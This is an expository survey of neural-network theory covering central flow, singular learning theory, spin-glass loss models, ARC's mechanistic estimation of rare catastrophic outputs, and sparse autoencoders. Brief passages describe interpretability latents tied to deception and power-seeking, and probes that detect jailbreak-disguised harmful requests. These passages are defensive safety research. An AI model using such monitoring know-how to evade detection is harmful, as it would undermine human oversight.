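Other models keep more detail than the central flow. On a convolutional network, *Edge Flow* (2026) and the central flow both matched gradient descent well, but the central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η and does not capture the overshoot when training first reaches the edge. *Rod Flow* (2026) followed gradient descent more precisely than the central flow on a two-weight loss. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) continues this work.

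The central flow successfully relaxes gradient flow's strong assumption that steps are infinitesimally small. It adds a correction to gradient flow, and the theory gives the condition under which the correction disappears. Because the theory treats the loss as a black box, it applies to many architectures but doesn't explain what any of them learns. For example, it predicts that a larger learning rate keeps the sharpness lower, but not how this changes the network's features.

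### A learner that samples its weights

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a theory of generalization. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) explains how researchers apply it to neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of data, is too hard to analyze directly, so researchers model it as an idealized Bayesian learner, derive predictions for that learner, and check them on networks trained with SGD. The talk acknowledges that this leaves a gap.

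The Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights. After n examples, it multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss on those examples, and rescales the result so that the total is 1. This gives the posterior, from which it draws its weights. A region of weights can gain a large share of the posterior by having a low loss or by being large. The free energy combines both:

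F = −ln(average of e^(−nL(w)) over the prior in the region).

For regions of equal prior probability, the one with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. Watanabe showed that, for large n,

F ≈ nL(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

where w₀ is the best setting in the region. The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m describe how much of the region is nearly as good as w₀. The fraction of the prior with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1) as ε goes to zero. A small λ means that good settings take up a lot of room.

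In a regular model, the minimum is a single point and the loss curves upward in every direction, so λ is half the number of parameters and m is 1. Neural networks are usually not regular. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights have no effect and can take any value. Such a model is singular, and its λ can be far below half the number of parameters.

This matters for generalization because the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. For a regular model with a billion parameters and a million examples, the formula gives 500, which is implausibly high. For a singular model of the same size, the excess loss can be small.

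### The loss a²b²

If the two-weight network has no ReLU, weights a and b, and a target of 0, its loss on the input 1 is a²b², apart from a factor of ½. This loss is zero along both axes. For comparison, a regular model with two parameters can have the loss a² + b². The prior is uniform on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1.

The fraction of the square where a² + b² is below ε is πε/4, so λ is 1 and m is 1. The fraction where a²b² is below ε is √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is ½ and m is 2. At ε = 0.0001 these fractions are 0.008% and 5.6%. With 10,000 examples, ln n is 9.21 and ln ln n is 2.22, and the free energies are:

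| Loss | λ | m | λ ln n | With the ln ln n term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.45 |
| a²b² | ½ | 2 | 4.61 | 2.39 | 3.01 |
| a² | ½ | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.73 |

The supposedly minor ln ln n term removes 48% of the leading penalty for a²b², and would still remove 24% with a trillion examples. If a²b² and a² + b² were the losses in two regions of equal prior probability, the leading terms would give odds of 100 to 1 for the first, while the exact odds are 630 to 1. For a²b² against a², the leading terms give even odds, while the exact odds are 5.6 to 1 for a²b².

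The same terms predict when a learner switches from a simple solution to a more accurate one. Adding 0.001 to a²b² gives the larger region a slightly worse minimum. The posterior puts more weight on that region at first, then shifts to the other as examples accumulate. The leading terms alone put the switch at about 4,170 examples, about a third below the exact answer of 6,160. Including the ln ln n term moves the estimate to 6,570, which is within 7% of the exact answer.

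### Is the expansion informative at realistic sample sizes?

In a debate in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one reader asked whether singular learning theory hadn't already explained why SGD generalizes, since simpler functions take up more of weight space and are therefore easier to find.

A critic replied that the theory describes the limit of infinitely many examples. Generalization means guessing correctly from few examples, and an overparameterized network is at the opposite extreme from that limit, with more weights than examples. A defender answered that the theory also covers finite samples. Its main claim is that the shape of the average loss governs learning from a finite dataset, and the defender cited examples in Watanabe's textbooks where the effects appear at ordinary sample sizes. The defender agreed that lower-order terms can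 outweigh the leading ones at any given sample size, but argued that this is also true of similar expansions used very successfully throughout physics and statistics, and that only experiments can show where they work.

The critic thought rough estimates and worked cases could also settle the question, and guessed that networks begin to generalize well before the leading terms become the largest. They held this view strongly for infinitely wide networks and fairly strongly for mildly overparameterized ones.

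The a²b² example gives each side some support, because the lower-order term is large but including it makes the expansion accurate. However, two parameters and 10,000 examples are very favorable conditions for the expansion. Suppose a network also has a weight c that adds only 0.0001c² to the loss. With 10,000 examples, the expansion's leading penalty for this weight is ½ ln n, or 4.6, but the exact penalty is 0.3 because the data barely constrain the weight. A large network may have very many directions like this, so the leading terms could greatly exaggerate how complex a solution is. This makes the critic's guess plausible for overparameterized networks, though it doesn't prove it.

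The critic also described a case in which the leading terms do not distinguish between solutions. Suppose the learner discards all weight settings whose outputs on the training data miss their targets by more than a fixed tolerance. Every remaining setting is equally good, and λ is 0 for every solution. If one function takes up 1% of the prior and another 0.01%, the first is 100 times as probable after training, and the whole difference comes from the bounded term that the expansion leaves out. The critic believed that generalization could be proved for this kind of learner without using local geometry, but had not published a proof.

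The critic also doubted that existing estimators of λ, which experiments rely on, come close to its true value. The usual method samples weights near the trained ones from a posterior in which n/ln n replaces n, and multiplies the average rise in the loss by n/ln n. With 10,000 examples, perfect sampling gives 0.39 for a²b² and 0.04 for the weight c, although λ is 0.5 in both cases. The estimate is therefore closer to the number of directions that the data constrain at the current sample size. That number may be more useful than λ for describing a trained network, but a successful prediction based on it would not confirm the expansion's leading terms. Deep linear networks are good for checking an estimator, because there are exact formulas for their λ.

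### From the posterior to gradient descent

Both sides agreed that Bayesian learning differs from SGD. The defender said the theory shows only that very large models can generalize, not why trained networks do, though knowing this would have spared theorists years of confusion. Another commenter added that the theory shows that neural networks strongly favor some solutions, but not why those solutions are good.

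Bayesian learning and gradient flow give different results on the a²b² loss. The minima form a cross, and the posterior is densest around its center, where more of the nearby parameters have low loss. With 10,000 examples, 18% of the posterior lies in the small square where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero, which holds only 1% of the prior. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant and stops at the first minimum it reaches. If it starts at a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, it stops at a = 0.85 and b = 0. From random starting points in the large square, it ends in the small one 3.5% of the time, which is more than the prior's 1% but only about a fifth of the posterior's 18%.

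The defender expects the posterior probabilities of different regions to determine, to a significant degree, where SGD goes, but leaves showing this to future work. One could test the idea by training many networks from random starting weights and comparing how often they end in each region with that region's posterior probability.

Such a test should use realistic step sizes. At the point where gradient flow stopped, the curvature is 2a², or 1.44. Gradient descent with a step size of 2 can't settle there, because it can't settle where the curvature is above 1. Starting from the same weights, it jumps across the cross several times and ends at a = −0.37, much closer to the center. In this case, assuming small steps makes gradient descent look less like a Bayesian learner than it is.

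## Treating the weights as random: from spin glasses to estimates without sampling

Whether gradient descent finds good weights depends on the shape of the loss. A large network's loss can have many local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and training could get stuck at a bad one. Yet researchers who trained large networks from many random starting weights got nearly the same performance each time. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) tried to explain this by treating much of the network as random.

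### A network as a spin glass

The output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths, each of which runs from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. A path is active if every unit on it is switched on. It then contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along the way, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Choromanska and colleagues made five main assumptions about this sum:

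- The input to each path is a standard normal number, independent of the inputs to all other paths.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the inputs are.
- The network is redundant, so a much smaller set of distinct weights could reproduce it almost exactly.
- All combinations of these distinct weights occur about equally often along the paths.
- The average squared weight is fixed.

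The first of these assumptions is drastic. A network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 units has 50,000 paths to each output, and each input feeds 500 of them. The assumption replaces the 100 inputs with 50,000 unrelated numbers.

Under these assumptions, the loss has the same formula as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of this energy, where the slope is zero in every direction. To leading order, a spin glass with 1,000 variables that corresponds to a network with three layers of weights has about 10¹⁵⁰ critical points, of which only around 10⁶ lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy. Nearly all the local minima are in this band, and the critical points above it are saddle points with many directions leading down. If large networks are similar,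 gradient descent should get past the saddles and stop in the band, where every minimum is almost as good as the best one.

Choromanska and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, training 1,000 networks at each of several widths from 25 to 500. The final test losses varied less in wider networks, as they did in simulations of larger spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 at width 25 to 0.41 at width 500, so finding the lowest training loss matters less in a wide network. The trend is real, but this is a weak test of the theory. The researchers had to rescale the losses with a fitted curve before comparing widths, and other theories could predict a narrower spread too.

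### What survives without most of the assumptions

Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked other theorists whether some could be dropped. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, divides the assumptions into seven and describes two as unrealistic. One, which Choromanska and colleagues had also criticized, is that paths do not share inputs. The other is that a path's activity does not depend on the input.

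Kawaguchi also points out that the desired outputs no longer appear in the spin-glass formula. The formula therefore gives a network the same loss surface whether its labels are true or random, so it can't explain anything that depends on the task.

He dropped five of the seven assumptions and kept only parts of the other two, namely that every path is active with the same probability ρ and that this activity is independent of the inputs and the weights. For squared error, he reached a stronger conclusion than the original one, that every local minimum is a global minimum.

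Kawaguchi's theorem for nonlinear networks still depends mostly on an assumption he kept, that a coin flip decides whether each ReLU unit is on. If a unit with weight w and input x is on with probability ρ, regardless of x, its average output is ρwx, which is linear in x. The theorem concerns the loss computed from this averaged output, so it is a theorem about deep linear networks.

It fails for the two-weight ReLU network with input 1 and target 1. If w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 0.5, the unit is off and the output is 0. Small changes to the weights leave the unit off, so the loss stays at ½ and gradient descent can't move. This is a local minimum with a high loss. Without the ReLU, the same weights give an output of −0.25, and gradient descent can reduce the loss. The title of *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) indicates that the problem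 isn't limited to one artificial example.

For networks that really are linear, Kawaguchi's result needs only mild conditions on the data and holds for any depth and width. He also found that saddle points can be harder to escape in deep linear networks than in shallow ones. With two weights and a target of 1, the loss near the origin is approximately ½ − w₁w₂, which curves downward along w₁ = w₂. With three weights it is approximately ½ − w₁w₂w₃, which has no curvature at the origin in any direction. Algorithms that escape saddle points by following downward curvature can therefore leave the origin in the two-weight case but have no such direction to follow in the three-weight case.

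Later work extended the spin-glass approach to other networks. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) linked residual networks to a more general spin glass. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU but still described the original assumptions as "very strong". Neither change addresses Kawaguchi's objection about the labels.

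### From arbitrary computations to a single average

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, uses random weights for a different purpose. It wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, including in situations too rare to turn up in testing.

ARC began much more broadly, with *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general way to estimate the result of a computation by reasoning about it, without a full proof. The presumption in the title is that quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose, as in an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, that an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. If someone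 then notices that the third condition holds whenever the second does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². New information can overturn an argument of this kind, but not a valid proof.

For years ARC had no standard for when such an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the standard that an estimate should do at least as well as random sampling. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, its researchers also turned to simpler models such as randomly initialized MLPs.

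Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every network architecture, some estimator can match this error in about the same time by deduction from the network's structure. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network that is no longer than roughly the list of its weights. Most interpretability research looks for explanations that people can understand, but ARC doesn't require this.

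As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into two parts. The first part is random, and the estimator has to average over the second part for a typical value of the first. A short explanation can't list the answers for every value of the first part.

ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" (deductive) estimator, but it gives an example. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 for all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation of why the other inputs would also produce 1, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ. If the output is always 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator would need that explanation to return 1.

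This is a very bold conjecture. It implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. The undefined term makes the general version hard to refute, but for any particular kind of network, one can check whether a proposed estimator outperforms sampling.

### One layer by hand

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents such an estimator for MLPs with independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. Theories of infinite width usually fix an input and average over all random networks, whereas here the weights are known and the average is over inputs. Averaging over networks as well would always give zero, because the output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so it would give no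 information about a particular network.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of the values in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The description of the inputs is therefore exact at the start, and the method updates it in two steps per layer:

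1. The weight matrix turns the old values into weighted sums. The new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones of the same order.
2. The nonlinearity mixes cumulants of different orders. The method expands it in Hermite polynomials, the ones that define the information exponent, and drops the terms that should be small.

Suppose two hidden units receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, each unit's output has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341. If the network's output were a weighted sum of these two outputs, its average would be 0.399 times the sum of the output weights, regardless of the covariance.

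It matters in the next layer. Call the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂, and let a unit in the second layer compute max(0, h₁ − h₂). The variance of h₁ − h₂ is 0.682 minus twice the covariance of h₁ and h₂. If c is the covariance of z₁ and z₂, the Hermite expansion gives

Cov(h₁, h₂) = 0.25c + 0.0796c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

For c = 0.6 this is 0.180, so the variance of h₁ − h₂ is 0.322. The mean of the ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v is 0.399√v. The estimate of the unit's average output improves as the description includes more cumulants:

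| Cumulants included | Estimated mean of max(0, h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 |
| Covariance as well | 0.227 |
| Fourth-order cumulant as well | 0.206 |
| Exact value | 0.178 |

The third-order cumulant is zero here by symmetry. Even the last estimate is 16% too high, because h₁ − h₂ is far from Gaussian. Both hidden units are off about 35% of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero. In a wide network, each unit sums hundreds of terms, and the result is much closer to Gaussian.

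Width also makes the Hermite expansion more accurate. At width 256, the correlation between two units in the first layer is typically about 1/16, and the first term alone gives 98% of their covariance after the ReLU. But a unit's correlation with itself is always 1, so the first term gives only 73% of its variance after the ReLU, at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these variances, and similar terms at higher orders, more accurately. When they removed this adjustment and a smaller one, the error stopped falling with width.

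### Error against compute

Wu and colleagues show that when the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. For K = 2, most of the computation is multiplying n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations per layer, as many as running n samples through the network. With n = 1,000, estimating from 1,000 samples gives a squared error of about a thousandth of the output's variance, while the method's squared error is on the order of a millionth, ignoring constant factors.

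Tracking higher orders takes more computation. For K of 3 or more, storing the highest-order cumulants in a factorized form saves a factor of about n. This version provably matches the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time if the depth is fixed and the desired error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial nonlinearities, but Wu and colleagues think it extends to others. In experiments, the method worked about as well with tanh and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

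For ReLU networks of width 256, they checked the estimates against averages over about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was around 10 to 100, and with eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. This fits their conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The ratio L/n also controls the corrections to infinite-width theory.

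These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often runs slower than sampling, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimized. That explanation is plausible, because matrix multiplications account for nearly all the operations in both methods.

### Rare events and training

The gains are larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average is a probability. Cumulant propagation used about as many operations as running 5,695 samples. If the true probability is about two in a million, that many samples will almost certainly contain no such event. The typical error of sampling is about ten times the probability, while the error of cumulant propagation was under 30% of it. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the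 alternatives they tried down to probabilities about a hundred times smaller.

Gradient descent also works on these estimates, because they vary smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on any input. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may be because the student's weights stop being random once training begins.

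They hope that this kind of training could make a model avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data. But the method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for text or photographs. The assumption about the weights is more realistic, because every MLP with the standard random initialization satisfies it before training. So the theory, unlike the spin-glass model, describes some real networks, but it does not yet cover useful ones.

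### What changes when the weights are trained

Training can create dependencies that random weights rarely produce. Suppose three hidden units each output +1 or −1, and the third output is always the product of the other two. Every pair can then be uncorrelated, as in the product task that a deep linear network could not learn. An estimate based only on means and covariances would give 0 for the average product of all three outputs, although the product is always 1. Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this case, but a similar rule for ten units would require tenth-order cumulants, and a wide network has impossibly many of those to track in full.

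ARC's plan is to give the estimator "advice" on which of these dependencies to track, and to update the advice after each step of training. ARC compares this to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the update rule would be the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

The closest ARC has come to trained networks is a two-layer MLP with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. ARC doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even in this case, since the largest cumulants may be of high order. As advice, it proposes the Hermite coefficients of the function that the network computes, which can be used to write the cumulants of the output as an infinite sum. *Competing with sampling* reported substantial progress but no complete solution. Brute force could approximate the sum if the hidden layer was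 enormous, but a layer that was only large required a more efficient method.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of fully trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some of them are recurrent, meaning that they read a list of numbers one at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. The three that ARC studied most closely were:

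| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into wedges and applies a different linear rule in each. In two of the wedges, the weights on the two input numbers differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the boundary between the network's two answers is slightly off. The size of this error in the boundary implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate and can be calculated without running any samples.

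For the network with 432 parameters, ARC found units that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that do the same while leaving one number out. ARC used this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But ARC could not explain most of the trained network's units and had no good way to account for the errors in its approximations. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

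By comparison, a random network with four hidden layers of width 256 has about 328,000 weights, and cumulant propagation easily beats sampling on it. But the two networks differ in architecture as well as training. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs even with random weights, because reusing weights can create complicated structure by chance. A trained MLP of similar size would be a cleaner comparison.

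David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little more than a year before becoming sceptical of its plans, and gives his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He thinks the central unsolved problem is "capacity allocation". An explanation has limited size and an algorithm has limited time to find it, so something has to determine which parts of a network's behavior matter enough to explain. He argues that explaining anything interesting requires solving this problem, that it seems extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to solve it.

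In the later post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher replies that much of the current agenda is newer than this critique. ARC now plans to watch for structure as training adds it to the network, and to turn that structure into advice for the estimator. This makes the search easier, because training shows when each piece appeared. But Matolcsi's problem remains, since the estimator still can't track everything that training adds.

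### The estimation contest

In 2026 ARC opened the problem of random networks to the public in a contest run with the platform AIcrowd, offering at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write an algorithm that receives a network's weights and estimates the average value of each unit within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, although the organizers expect the best algorithms to be mechanistic.

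According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, while Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. The budget in each phase is enough to run roughly 65,000 samples. The ratio of depth to width has fallen from 0.125 to 0.016, which is about the ratio in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. If their conjecture about depth is right, mechanistic methods should have a much better chance in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet. All of its networks have random weights, so it can't test ARC's plan for trained ones.

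## Assuming that trained networks store sparse, linear features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field want to explain language models with billions of parameters, far larger than the networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*. Much of their work rests on two assumptions about a network's activations, the numbers that its units output at some point in the computation:

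- Linearity: each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
- Sparsity: out of a very large number of features, only a few are active at once.

Linearity here describes how a network stores a feature, not how it computes it. Whether a sentence is sarcastic is a highly nonlinear function of its words, but a network could still store the answer along a single direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a familiar example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" produces the vector for "queen".

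Real networks could satisfy these assumptions, whereas no real network is infinitely wide. Nobody knows how many networks satisfy them, so whether the assumptions are strong or weak is an empirical question.

In language models, most units seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't identify features simply by looking at individual units. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for many such directions, because random directions in it barely overlap. The small overlaps that remain cause interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active.

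### Two features in one dimension

To study when superposition pays, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature.

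In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features have values of 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.3.

Suppose each of the two features is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one is active 9.5% of the time, and both are active only 0.25% of the time. The squared error averages 1/3 when both are active, so the expected loss from storing both features is about 0.0008. Storing only the first and guessing a constant for the second gives a loss of at least 0.016, about 19 times as much.

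The ReLU is essential because, without it, an active first feature would produce a negative value for the second, and sharing would give twice the loss of ignoring the second feature. Elhage and colleagues use Saxe and colleagues' analysis of deep linear networks to explain why superposition never lowers the loss in a linear model.

If the two features are equally important, sharing is better than ignoring one of them when each is active less than about 57% of the time. If each is active 5% of the time, sharing is better as long as the second feature is at least about 1/37 as important as the first. The best weights change abruptly at these boundaries. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in trained networks and call this a phase change.

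Sparsity alone does not always make sharing better than ignoring one feature, however. If the two features are active 5% of the time but always together, sharing gives a slightly worse loss of 0.0167. Many features of real text are correlated, and Elhage and colleagues say they are far from a comprehensive theory of such cases. With 400 independent features in 30 dimensions, their networks arranged the features into pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspected that this elegant geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, and thought it "very unclear" what would generalize to real networks.

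### From the assumptions to a tool

In a real network, researchers can measure the activations h but not the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the features by assuming linearity and sparsity. It computes

z = ReLU(Ah + a) and ĥ = Dz + d,

and training adjusts A, a, D and d to minimize the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active latents (the entries of z). Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and researchers hope this direction matches a feature of the original network. There are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest latents.

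In the toy model, an SAE with directions 1 and −1 recovers either feature when only that feature is active, though the penalty shrinks its value slightly. But if the features are 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5. The latent values (0.8, 0.3) reconstruct this exactly, but so do (0.5, 0), which have a smaller penalty. Training therefore favors the wrong values, and the error can't be detected from the reconstruction, which is nearly perfect.

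SAEs have nonetheless found latents in small transformers that responded to DNA sequences or legal terminology. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. According to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others related to deception, power-seeking and bias. Researchers could also change the model's behavior by manipulating the latents.

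### Features that are not single directions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues challenged the linearity assumption. On this broader view, a feature can occupy a space of a few dimensions instead of a single direction.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. Moving forward one day is then a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which no single direction can represent. An SAE could still reconstruct all seven points perfectly by using one latent per day. The latents would look like seven separate features, although the angles between their directions would still reflect the circle. Monday's direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. A researcher who looked at the latents one at a time would correctly identify the days but miss the circular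 structure that lets the network count from one day to another.

### Tests with known features

An SAE can also fail when both assumptions are true. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

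When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to identify them.

In a more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of samples and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the features those three recovered were among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct the activations well while missing most features.

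### Random networks and random directions

Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so researchers often score the latents instead. A language model describes the texts that activate a latent, and a language model then uses the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, will activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high score shows that the network has learned something.

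Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the SAEs' interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models. As a control, they replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

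One possible reason is that the text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a tiny fraction of all words. If the input to a layer is h = Dz with a sparse z, multiplying it by a random matrix M gives (MD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can find the same sparse structure before and after the layer. Heap and colleagues also found evidence in small experiments that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser.

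The trained and random models did differ in what activated their latents. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust average scores, but it isn't evidence that SAEs fail to find anything the network has learned.

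Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model and randomized part of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, while freezing either the latents' directions (the decoder) or the weights that determine what activates each latent (the encoder). In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The editing score in the table measures how well researchers can use latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others:

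| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different SAE designs, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that existing measures cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. But the soft-frozen version is a weak control because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn far enough to overlap with it by 0.6, while random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions overlap by about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they do clearly worse on both measures in the table.

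In one comparison, an SAE with frozen random directions matched a fully trained one on another test. Researchers picked the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified texts. Both SAEs scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

### Comparisons with simple methods

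If SAEs find the concepts that a network uses, they should help with tasks outside interpretability, such as probing, in which a small classifier is trained to predict some property of a text from the network's activations. The usual baseline is a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the activations. A probe on a few SAE latents might need less data and rely less on irrelevant patterns.

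In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the core experiments on a Llama model. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on test data. When SAE probes were among the options, the probes were chosen for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no overall improvement when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe.

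Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in early 2025 on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with new "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

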